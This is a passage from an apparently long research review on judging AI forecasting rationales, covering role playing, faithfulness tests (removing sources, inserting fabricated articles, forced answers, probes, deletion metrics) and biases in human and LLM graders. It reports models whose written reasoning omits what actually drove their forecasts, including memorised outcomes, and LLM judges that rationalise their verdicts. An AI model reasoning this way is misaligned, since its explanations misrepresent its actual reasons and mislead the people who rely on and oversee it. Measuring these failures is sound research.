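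There is a plausible case for the N item, norms and protocols. Mellers and colleagues discuss a tournament-style question about whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Someone reading headlines about a majority in favour might have expected recognition soon, but someone who knew the institution better would also have known that permanent members of the Security Council have many ways to delay a vote. They used this example to explain why they expected political knowledge to help, and people who scored higher on their knowledge tests were somewhat more accurate. But the tests didn't measure whether forecasters used their knowledge to work out what someone would do.

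Pronouns are weaker evidence. In ACE, Karvetski and colleagues found that better forecasters favoured first-person over third-person pronouns. Trained forecasters also used fewer third-person pronouns in rationales of the same length. This could mean that good forecasters spend less time on what other people will do, but it could equally mean that they write "Macron" instead of "he".

Telling people to follow the full checklist and grading them on it made their rationales longer but didn't clearly make their forecasts more accurate. None of these tournament results isolates the benefit of thinking about power-players, rules or other perspectives.

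### Role thinking and simulated interaction

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong studied the question more directly in *Role Thinking* (2011), using conflicts whose real outcomes they knew. They tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes, which they call role thinking. The forecaster using it considers how each party will view the situation, then predicts what the parties will decide.

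In *Role Thinking*, 27 naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers treated as experts, and 103 second-year university students made 208 forecasts about nine conflicts. Role thinking did not improve their accuracy. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a paragraph about each side's motives will improve a forecast, particularly as Green and Armstrong note that unaided judgement in earlier research was little better than guessing.

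Acting out the conflict worked much better. When novices acted out the same nine conflicts, their groups' decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. In this method, called role playing, an administrator assigns the parts and uses the group's decision as the forecast. It is also called simulated interaction when people in conflicting roles deal with one another. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) gives the example of a company predicting how competitors would respond to a price cut. He recommends matching the exercise to the real situation in its key respects and choosing players who somewhat resemble the people they represent.

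Green had found a similar gap in an earlier comparison. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where Armstrong taught, gives the figures for five conflicts.

| Method | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | Students | 27% |
| Game theory | 21 game theorists | 28% |
| Role playing | 352 students | 61% |

Game theorists did no better than chance at this task, even though game theory is the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others will do.

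One objection is that the conflicts may have suited role-players. Green tested this by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred, and the game theorists did better than before. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a commentary on the earlier comparison, Armstrong argues that the original design had biases that favoured game theory.

A more serious limitation is that, although hundreds of people took part, one comparison used only five conflicts and the other only nine. If one conflict is easy to act out, dozens of groups will get it right for the same reason, so their answers aren't independent successes. All of these results also come from Green, Armstrong or both, and Armstrong was already recommending role playing before the later experiments. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but independent researchers would need to repeat the experiments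 with many more conflicts.

It isn't certain why acting out the roles works better than thinking them through alone. Perhaps a person working alone can list what each side wants but has trouble following a chain of responses. In a group, the person playing Macron doesn't have to imagine how the Socialists will answer an offer, because someone playing the Socialists answers it.

For the French question, a researcher could recruit 20 groups and ask each to play Macron, his prime minister and the main party leaders. If the person playing Macron dissolved the Assembly in three groups, the forecast would be 15%. Even if the players behaved exactly like the politicians, this forecast would be rough, because three out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%.

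Having a single bot write a paragraph about each side's motives is closer to role thinking than to simulated interaction. If the bot resembles people in this respect, prompting it for more actor modelling could raise its score on the five-step scheme without improving its forecasts. A developer could instead give each role to a separate copy of the model, with its own instructions and private information, and let the copies negotiate. The human experiments are a reason to try this, but they don't show that it would work, because a language model may play a Socialist leader much less realistically than a student does.

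### Changing one actor's incentive

Existing grades for AI rationales show little about whether the rationales model people's incentives and beliefs. None of Prophet Arena's five dimensions requires a forecaster to discuss what anyone wants or believes. WorldReasoner compares events, so an agent can earn credit for predicting Lecornu's resignation without explaining why he would resign. Coding the text with the five-step scheme would help, but a model can write fluently about incentives that had no effect on its forecast.

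A researcher can test this by changing one actor's incentive and checking whether the probability moves in the right direction:

1. Write a news summary for a question that depends largely on one person's decision, such as whether a president will call an early election. Setting it in an invented country keeps the model from recalling a real outcome.
2. Write a second version that changes only that person's incentive. In one version the president's party would lose 50 seats, and in the other it would gain 50.
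3. Ask several people which version should have the higher probability, before anyone sees the model's forecasts, and keep only the pairs on which they agree.
4. Write a control version that changes something irrelevant, such as which newspaper published the poll.
5. Run the model several times on each version, in separate sessions, and compare the average probabilities.

If a model uses the incentive, its forecast should move in the agreed direction, and by more than it moves in the control. The forecaster who counts past dissolutions would answer 15% both times and fail, even if 15% was a reasonable answer to the original question. One pair is weak evidence because probabilities vary between runs. With 40 unrelated pairs, a model whose forecasts moved at random would get at least 26 directions right only about 4% of the time.

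A model could still pass without social understanding. News that a leader is ahead in the polls often comes before a snap election, and the model could have learned that association in training without representing what the leader wants. Its response would then be closer to a forecast from similar past cases than to one based on the president's incentives and beliefs.

A harder version of the test changes what one actor knows. In an example based on the second 15% rationale, Macron privately decides that if his government falls, he would rather dissolve the Assembly than name another prime minister. In one version of the news summary, nobody outside his office knows this. In the other, the Socialists learn of the plan through a leak that Macron doesn't know about. They don't want an election either, so they become less willing to bring down the government. The numbers below are invented,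 like those in the rationale.

| | Government falls | Dissolution if it falls | Dissolution if it survives | Overall chance of dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 50% | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Macron's plan stays secret | 50% | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| The Socialists learn of the plan | 20% | 60% | 5% | 16% |

Macron's intentions are identical in the last two rows. A forecaster who considers only his incentives will give both about 33%. One who also considers what the Socialists know will give the leaked version a much lower probability. A leak suits this comparison better than a public threat because a threat would make it embarrassing for Macron to back down, which would change his incentives again.

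The example also shows why step 3 of the test matters. A researcher who assumed that a greater willingness to dissolve always raises the forecast would mark 16% as a failure, even though it is the better answer once the Socialists know about that willingness.

The same pair of summaries can test whether a model can infer a belief and whether it uses that belief in its forecast. In a separate session, the researcher asks the model, for each summary, whether the Socialists know about Macron's plan. If the model answers correctly both times but forecasts 33% for both versions, it can infer what the Socialists know but hasn't applied it. If the forecast falls to 16% but the rationale doesn't mention the leak, the model has used information that it left out of its explanation. The five-step scheme would then underrate the model's reasoning, because the scheme scores only the text.

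## Testing whether the rationale reflects what produced the forecast

To find out what a model left out of its rationale, researchers change the information the model receives, or cut its reasoning short, and compare the effect on the forecast with the effect on the rationale. Close reading of the rationale won't reveal these omissions.

### Reasons written to fit a number

Two hypothetical bots forecast on 11 October 2025, the day after Macron reappointed Lecornu, whether the new government will lose a no-confidence vote before the end of the year. Both answer 62% and give the same rationale: "Lecornu has no majority, and the Assembly has brought down two governments in under a year. A third defeat is more likely than not." The first bot reached 62% by weighing those two facts, while the second copied the number from a prediction market and then wrote the rationale to justify it.

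Both rationales are coherent, because the text and the number both point towards a defeat. Only the first bot's rationale is faithful, but no grader could tell them apart, since the words are identical. Even the strict alignment grade in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* doesn't help much, because the second bot could work backwards from 62% to evidence weights that produce it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) calls this kind of writing advocacy, because each step makes sense but serves only to defend an answer the model had already settled on.

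*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) labels 1,456 rationales for football forecasts by topic, such as injuries, recent form or betting odds, but warns that a label doesn't show whether the model used that information to make its forecast.

Something like the second bot's behaviour appears in real forecasts. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. A model that followed this instruction should have done about equally well on both sets if they were equally difficult. But the instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between the sets, and 33% on politics and geopolitics questions.

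The models' reasoning traces showed little sign of this. For the three models trained specifically to reason, an audit rated 99.4% of the traces logically consistent and 98.8% free of facts from after the cutoff. Yet those models' Brier scores were 0.097 better on the older questions, compared with 0.067 better for the other six models.

The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the outcomes, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model's training data, they scored about the same. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek-V3.2 had memorized outcomes, which improved forecasts whose stated reasoning showed no sign of it.

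*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models relied on hidden cues, such as a suggested answer, without mentioning them in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues introduced tests that force an early answer the same year. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced them. These studies are a reason to test forecasters, but results from tests with planted hints may not hold for ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

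### Removing one source

A direct test is to give a model a question and several articles, record its forecast and reasoning, then remove one article and run the model again. There are four possible results.

| | Text changes | Text stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast changes** | What a faithful text should do, though a grader still has to check that it mentions the source | The source influenced the forecast, and the text doesn't reveal it |
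| **Forecast stays the same** | The model discussed a source it didn't need | The source made no difference, or another source contains the same information |

Suppose instead that the first bot's rationale isn't faithful. One of the bot's five articles reports that Socialist leaders are threatening to vote against Lecornu. Without that article, the bot's forecast falls from 62% to 48%, but its rationale is still the two sentences about the missing majority and the fallen governments. The last sentence, that a defeat is more likely than not, no longer fits the forecast. The same reasons accompany two forecasts 14 points apart, so they can't explain the difference.

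A rationale that omits something the forecast depended on can mislead people who want to act on the forecast. This forecast depended partly on the Socialists, with whom Lecornu could bargain. One of Lecornu's advisers who reads the rationale would conclude that the danger comes from arithmetic and history, neither of which Lecornu can change.

Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher has to rule out chance, because a model often gives different probabilities when run twice on the same prompt. If the bot's answers have a standard deviation of 8 points, two runs with the same articles will differ by 14 points or more about one time in five. If the researcher averages ten runs with the article and ten without, chance will produce a gap that large only about once in 10,000 tries.

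Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues published this test in July 2026 in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model that the company Eternis had trained to forecast. Some of the authors work at Eternis and others at Goodfire, whose AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback. Each question asks for a short answer, such as the name of the court that will hold a hearing, and the model also gives the probability that its answer is right.

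The researchers removed one article at a time from 354 questions, making 1,303 removals in all. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the probabilities. They measured changes in the reasoning traces by comparing words and character sequences. Because the wording varies from run to run, they counted only changes larger than the usual difference between runs on the original prompt.

Removals that changed the forecast more tended to change the reasoning more, but the rank correlation was only 0.22, where 1 would mean that ranking the removals by either change gives the same order. The probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

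That 23% is much less certain than it looks. Sarfati and colleagues expected the shifts in probability to stand out from variation between runs, but a 5-point threshold doesn't ensure that when each average comes from three runs. If the model's stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 6.6 points between runs, chance alone would push 35% of removals over the threshold, the same share that the study found. That much variation is plausible because the model often changes its answer between runs. Some of the 460 "influential" articles may therefore have had no influence.

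The test can also err in the other direction. When a removal has no effect on the reasoning, random variation will still make the text look slightly more changed than usual about half the time. If the test detected every removal that affected the reasoning, the 23% would mean that the reasoning was unaffected in about 46% of cases. These figures don't show which error is larger.

The measure of wording is also crude. Changing "the Socialists will vote against him" to "the Socialists won't vote against him" reverses the argument but barely affects the score. The researchers also compared the model's confidence in its answers, so a removal that changed the answer could count as having no effect if the confidence stayed the same. The experiment is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect what produced its forecast, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

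### Inserting a misleading source

Removing real articles tests whatever influence they had on the forecast. A researcher can also add a fabricated article designed to change the forecast, then check whether the rationale mentions it. In the Lecornu example, the fabricated article might report that thirty of his allies have decided to abandon him. If the forecast rises from 62% to 80% and the rationale still mentions only the majority and the fallen governments, it has left out the information that changed the forecast.

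Sarfati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and used a Claude Sonnet model to judge whether the forecaster cited the article and accepted it. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on another 14.7%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions, or 2.9% of those where the article influenced the forecast.

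The researchers counted a question as disclosed if any of its three runs cited the fabricated article, which slightly overstates disclosure. Counting each run separately raises the undisclosed share to 3.8%. More importantly, 135 of the 489 questions came with no real articles, so the fabricated article was the only one the model had. It would be hard to explain a forecast on those questions without mentioning it.

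The 23% and the 2.9% aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of removals and the second a share of questions, and one test looks for a change in wording while the other looks for a citation. Their ratio therefore doesn't show that the model omits real evidence eight times as often as false evidence. Still, it's plausible that the model omits real evidence more often. A fabricated article that points strongly towards one answer is an obvious thing to write about, whereas a real article may shift the forecast a little without becoming one of the main reasons for it. If so, readers can expect a trace to include the most dramatic evidence but can't assume that it includes everything that mattered.

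### Forcing an answer before any reasoning

A researcher can also make the model answer immediately after the prompt. If it forecasts 62% before writing anything, it didn't need the written reasoning to reach that forecast. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model has determined its answer before the reasoning starts.

Sarfati and colleagues tried this with a larger version of the forecaster, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They gave it an empty reasoning section so that it went straight to the answer, then compared the results with runs in which it reasoned as usual. Its answer without reasoning matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the 302 questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. The model's confidence hardly depended on reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the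 two conditions on the main set.

Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on that set. It usually made the model favour its leading answer more strongly. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led the model to the correct answer just 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the reasoning traces are unfaithful. The model reads the question and the articles before it gives a forced answer, and it may weigh them as it reads. An experienced forecaster can see the Socialists' threat, think "about 60%" at once, and afterwards accurately write down the threat as the reason. Forced answers show whether the model needed to write out its reasoning to reach the forecast. To find out whether the stated reasons produced the forecast, a researcher needs removal or insertion.

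The result may also depend on the kind of question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at different points in their reasoning. They compared the answers these models gave with the answers another model inferred from the text so far. On multiple-choice questions that mainly required recall, the interrupted models could often give the answer long before it could be inferred from the text. On difficult graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answers improved at almost the same pace as the other model's inferences, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was using the written reasoning to reach its answer. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for GPT-OSS.

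Many of the Eternis questions may be closer to recall than they seem. The 8B model was right 86% to 94% of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time otherwise. If much of the task is finding a name in the articles, that could explain why the larger model can often do it without writing anything first. A question about how Macron and the Socialists will respond to each other might require more written reasoning, but these experiments don't test that.

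### Reading the model's activations

Researchers can look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of relying on what it writes. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from these activations. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to estimate whether the 8B model's answer would be correct, then checked whether that estimate changed when they removed or inserted an article.

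Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, shifts in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.57 with shifts in the stated probability and matched their direction 84% of the time. In the 107 removals where the forecast changed but the reasoning didn't, the probe's output still shifted by an average of 0.065, in the right direction 79% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a lie detector for unfaithful reasoning.

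That description goes too far. The 0.57 covers both experiments, while the 0.22 for the text covers only removals, so the two figures aren't a fair comparison. The probe and the stated probability also come from the same runs, so both will rise if the model happens to be more confident in one run than in another, even if the missing article had nothing to do with it. And the probe measures a change in confidence, not its cause. In the Lecornu example, it might detect the fall from 62% to 48%, but only removing the article would show the researcher that the Socialist threat mattered.

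Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from a different set of tools for reading activations. Their system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 runs, so the original names were evidently causing it.

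Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three activation-reading tools than with the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. None of these tools was a probe trained for forecasting, so the result doesn't directly contradict Sarfati and colleagues. But it suggests that reading activations can't yet replace changing the prompt and running the model again.

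*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when an explanation omits a cause, the process that wrote the explanation may not have used the cause, or may have used it without naming it. Prompt edits can't distinguish these possibilities. Doing so requires examining the model's internals. In either case, the explanation is incomplete for someone relying on the forecast.

### Deleting the passages a model cites

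The first two tests start from the sources. Another starts from the rationale, deleting the passages it cites to see whether the forecast depended on them. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two measures for this. *Comprehensiveness* is the change in the prediction after deleting the cited passages, and *sufficiency* is the change after deleting everything else.

If *f*(*x*) is the forecast from the full text *x*, and *r* is the set of cited passages, the versions used in recent forecasting work are

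comprehensiveness = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)|

sufficiency = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone)|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the change counts. DeYoung and colleagues kept the sign for comprehensiveness, so a prediction that became more confident after the deletion scored below zero. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the forecast should change when its reasons are deleted. It also has low sufficiency, despite the name, because the cited passages should be enough to reproduce the forecast.

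Deleting almost any text can change a model's answer, so the researcher needs to compare the effect of deleting the cited passages with that of deleting random passages of similar length. The next table continues the Lecornu example, with invented averages over many runs. The bot cites one passage about his lack of a majority and one about the fallen governments.

| Text given to the bot | Forecast | Change from 62% |
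|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% | – |
| Everything except the two cited passages | 59% | 0.03 |
| Everything except two random passages | 57% | 0.05 |
| Only the two cited passages | 45% | 0.17 |
| Only two random passages | 50% | 0.12 |

The passages the bot cites score 0.03 on comprehensiveness and 0.17 on sufficiency, both worse than random passages. The cited passages therefore mattered less to the forecast than random ones, which fits the earlier finding that an uncited article shifted the forecast by 14 points.

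The comparison also prevents an explanation from passing just by citing the entire input. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that such an explanation always satisfies a test that deletes only what the explanation leaves out. Its sufficiency in the formula above would be zero, the perfect score. But a random selection of the same length would also include the entire input, so the explanation would score no better than the random selection.

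*SAE-Audit* (Shen, November 2026) applied these measures to forecasts of whether clinical trials would finish or stop early. Two models read 250 trial protocols, the documents that set out how each trial will run. They predicted each trial's outcome and quoted up to five pieces of evidence. Shen then deleted the quoted passages and asked the models again.

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
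| Average change after deleting cited / random passages | 0.152 / 0.110 | 0.109 / 0.091 |
| Average change when keeping only cited / random passages | 0.226 / 0.275 | 0.140 / 0.174 |
| Forecasts that stayed exactly the same after deleting cited passages | 37% | 14% |
| Changes in the expected direction, among forecasts that changed | 73% | 74% |

Deleting the cited passages affected DeepSeek's forecasts 1.4 times as much as deleting random ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra's 1.2 times as much. The citations were therefore only slightly better than a random selection at identifying what drove the forecasts.

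The 37% is the easiest figure to misread, because DeepSeek used only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of five percentage points. If its underlying estimate fell by 2 points, the rounded answer would stay the same about 60% of the time. In addition, 16% to 19% of the models' quotations didn't match anything in the protocol, so there was no passage to delete. Those quotations are a failure of soundness, and they also make the deletion test less informative.

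The results were better on another task, estimating how many people a trial would enrol. For both models, deleting the cited passages had about 1.8 times the effect of deleting random ones. DeepSeek gave the same estimate after deletion in 9% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 25%. How faithful a model appears can therefore depend a lot on the task, and neither of these tasks involves politics.

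### Redundant sources, remembered facts and small models

A model can fail these tests even when its rationale is faithful. Suppose two of the bot's articles report the Socialists' threat, and the rationale cites one of them. Removing either article leaves the forecast at 61%, because the other contains the same news, while removing both lowers it to 48%. A researcher who removed articles one at a time would wrongly conclude that the threat hardly mattered. To avoid this error, researchers can group articles by what they report and remove each group together. Clinical-trial protocols also repeat information, so redundancy could account for some of Shen's unchanged forecasts.

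The model may have already learned the same fact from its training data. If it learned there that Macron's camp has no majority, deleting an article containing that fact would leave its 62% forecast unchanged, even if the fact was the real reason for the forecast.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites this reliance on internal knowledge as one reason existing faithfulness tests don't suit the explanations that language models give for their own answers. It also argues that the same prompt can produce different answers, that trivial edits such as removing a comma can change a prediction, and that unnatural edits may lead a model to refuse to answer.

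The tests are still worth using, but they should account for variation between runs and sensitivity to small edits. Repeated runs address the variation, and random deletions help with the sensitivity by showing how much the forecast changes when arbitrary text is removed. Neither Shen's study nor the Eternis study applies both safeguards fully. Shen drew only one random set of passages per protocol, and in the Eternis study, Sarfati and colleagues ran each prompt only three times.

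Internal knowledge is harder to deal with, because the model may remember a fact that has been deleted from the article. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that if a prediction stays the same after the information it was supposedly based on is removed, researchers can treat this as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. That is reasonable if the rationale claims to depend on the article, but not if it states a fact that the model also remembers. Changing the fact works better than deleting it. If the article says that the Socialists have promised to abstain, the model can't as easily fill in the original threat from memory. The altered-incentive test works the same way.

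It's also uncertain how far the Eternis results apply to other forecasters. The removals, insertions and probes were all done on a specialised model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading general-purpose models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models how an input would have to change to alter their answer, and larger models were more often right. But Boppana and colleagues found that larger models settle on answers to recall questions earlier in their reasoning, so larger models may give post-hoc explanations more often, as well as more accurate ones. Shen's results show that newer general-purpose models can also cite passages that made little difference.

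Better prompts may not solve the problem. In the study of counterfactual explanations, giving models more guidance about what a good rationale looks like made their explanations more like human ones but less faithful to the models' own decisions. A developer who judged the change only by reading the explanations would have thought they had improved.

Imperfect explanations can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people who read a model's explanation were better at predicting its answers to altered questions, although the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Graders could check a forecasting bot's rationale in a similar way by showing it to people, asking them how the bot's forecast would change if the Socialists promised to abstain, and then running the bot on that version to see whether they were right.

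### Faithful and still unsound

Passing all of these tests would show that a rationale reports the model's real reasons, but those reasons could still be bad. In the insertion experiment, Eternis-Forecaster relied on a fabricated article and cited it on 81% of questions. Like the Article 12 rationale, its reasoning disclosed what had influenced the forecast, but that information was false.

Suppose the Lecornu bot rewrites its rationale to include the missing reason: "The Socialists are threatening to vote against him, which adds 14 points." Removing the article about the threat lowers the forecast by 14 points, so the claim is faithful. But the Socialists may be bluffing to win a concession, or the article may be a month old and refer to a different budget. Even if the threat is real, 14 points may be far too much or too little. The removal test gives the same result in each case, because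 it checks only whether the article changed the model's forecast as the rationale claims.

A faithful rationale does make the error easier to find. A fact-checker who reads the new rationale knows to look into the Socialists' threat. If they had only the original, they would confirm that Lecornu had no majority and that two governments had fallen, and would have no reason to open the article that changed the forecast by 14 points.

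## How human and AI graders misjudge rationales

Most graders give a rationale an overall verdict instead of checking each claim in it. In these verdicts, human graders give too much credit for length, and both people and language models can be swayed by information unrelated to the quality of the reasoning, including how the forecast turned out.

### What forecasters reward in each other's rationales

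In the last season of ACE, the Good Judgment Project showed some rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a second platform, who rated their usefulness from 1 (no use of the CHAMPS KNOW checklist) to 5 (excellent use). The raters had already forecast the same questions, but they didn't see the probability that went with each rationale.

Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with EQM scores on 5,190 rationales, each with at least three ratings. They made the same comparison in Team Dynamics, the later experiment in which people forecast quantities and rated how much a rationale helped them update their own forecast.

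| Correlation with accuracy | Human ratings | EQM scores |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, 5,190 single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| ACE, 141 forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Team Dynamics, 42,809 single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Team Dynamics, 2,221 forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In ACE, the ratings barely predicted whether a single forecast would be accurate. They were much more closely related to length, correlating at 0.62 with the square root of the word count. (The square root makes going from 25 to 100 words count as much as going from 100 to 225.) But length had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the accuracy of the same forecasts.

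The raters tended to favour concrete, factual rationales and mark down vague or instinctive ones, and these preferences were usually right. But they misjudged how much each feature mattered. In a regression that included all the patterns and length, Extreme Confidence was the strongest predictor of an inaccurate forecast, yet it had almost no effect on the ratings.

Individual raters also disagreed a lot, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.24. That disagreement can't explain the 0.07, because each rationale had an average of about 11 ratings. Two raters' grades correlated at 0.33, which implies that the average of 11 ratings would correlate at about 0.84 with the average of another 11. The raters as a group were therefore measuring something other than accuracy fairly consistently.

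GPT-4o saw the probability and the human raters didn't, so we can't conclude that it reads rationales three times as well as people do. The EQM weights also came from the accuracy of 28,542 earlier rationales, while the raters had only a checklist and their own judgement. And a rationale can be useful to a fellow forecaster without being sound, for example if it misreads a good poll but links to it.

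The Team Dynamics result is harder to explain. Raters still favoured longer rationales (correlation 0.53), but their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than EQM scores did. EQM may have done worse here partly because its weights came from a tournament with different questions and a different kind of forecast. A rationale about a quantity may also reveal the author's estimate, which raters can compare with their own. With only 24 questions, the difference of 0.03 could also be due to chance.

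EQMs still did better at ranking forecasters. Averaging over many rationales removes much of the luck but not the effect of a person's habits, so human raters keep giving extra credit to someone who always writes at length. That could explain why averaging helped the human ratings less.

### Grading after the outcome is known

The ACE raters could still revise their own forecasts after rating a tip, so they didn't know how the question would resolve. People who grade old forecasts often know the outcome, which changes how they judge the reasoning.

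In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The physician had the same information in both versions of the case, but the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it killed the man.

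Near the end of the experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they still showed the bias.

Every student had rated both versions, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably made the effect smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each saw only one version. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success. Among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was still 0.64, with a wide margin of error.

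The bias can outweigh a difference in quality. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students read about a classmate who drew cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20 each. In one condition, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards. So the classmate who lost had made the better decision, but after a loss, 12 students became less willing to let the classmate choose again and three became more willing. After a win, one became less willing and 13 became more willing.

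Outcomes are sometimes relevant. Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a good result is some evidence that the decision-maker knew something useful. So if a forecaster who writes only 35 words turns out to be right, the rationale is no better, but there is a small reason to think the forecaster knew more than they wrote and to trust them a little more next time.

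Knowing the outcome also makes it seem to have been more likely beforehand, an effect called hindsight bias. For example, "Macron can name another prime minister" seems like the decisive point to a grader who knows that he did, but the same sentence would seem naive if he had called an election instead.

### Whether LLM judges have the same bias

*BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar weakness in LLM judges, called fallacy-oversight bias: they reward a correct conclusion and overlook the faulty logic behind it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gives the example of an answer that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. The conclusion is right, but the same rule would make 3.1 greater than 3.85.

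*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) also provides some indirect evidence. In this study, GPT-4o audited the reasoning of models that played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-4o's verdicts differed from those of most human raters. The paper attributes this to an "action-centric outcome bias", apparently meaning that GPT-4o gave too much weight to a player's move when it assessed the reasoning behind it.

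Nobody appears to have published a direct test for forecasting, in which an LLM judge would grade the same rationale with different outcomes. For the French question, a researcher could submit the 10% rationale in three separate sessions: one with no outcome, one with a note that the question resolved No, and one with a note that it resolved Yes. Any consistent difference in the grades would be outcome bias.

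If knowing the outcome biases a judge, telling the judge to ignore the outcome may not remove the bias. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that LLM judges changed their scores when they saw earlier scores. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor giving an explicit warning reduced the effect, though the researchers tried these remedies on only one combination of model and task.

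### Judges that rationalise their verdicts

An LLM judge usually explains its grade, and that explanation can be as unfaithful as a forecaster's rationale. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested this by giving five small open models a document and two summaries of it, and asking which summary was better. In most tests, the two summaries had the same content in different words, so a judge had no good reason to prefer either.

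The researchers then added irrelevant cues. In one test they padded one of the summaries with redundant text, and in another they rewrote it in a more confident tone. They compared three ways of judging:

- **Direct:** the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation.
- **Rubric:** the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Evidence first:** the judge writes notes with quotations on each criterion, then scores the summaries using only those notes, and only then gives a verdict.

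| | Direct | Rubric | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in verdicts for the padded summary (percentage points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echo the padding cue | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Rise in verdicts for the confident summary (percentage points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

The ranges cover the five models. A judge that prefers the padded summary and then praises its "detail" is rationalising, because the padding adds no detail. Surprisingly, the rubric made this worse. One possible explanation is that the published rubric prompt requires the verdict before the explanation, so the judge may have picked a winner and then used the criteria to defend it.

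Labels produced less consistent results. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program. When they swapped the labels, the direct judges hardly moved towards the newly favoured summary, although the effect should have reversed if the labels drove the verdicts. In a further test, the researchers swapped the labels, collected a verdict, then revealed the true labels. Direct judges changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time, and evidence-first judges 5% to 22%.

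Evidence-first judging looks promising, but the study gives no confidence intervals and covers summaries rather than forecasts. Evidence-first judges correctly called most of the equivalent pairs ties, but that doesn't show how well they would resist padding when one text is better.

Larger studies support part of the remedy. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reason before answering are less influenced by length and order. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first, although a few of the strongest models stayed about as consistent on hard comparisons.

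### Training a forecaster on its grades

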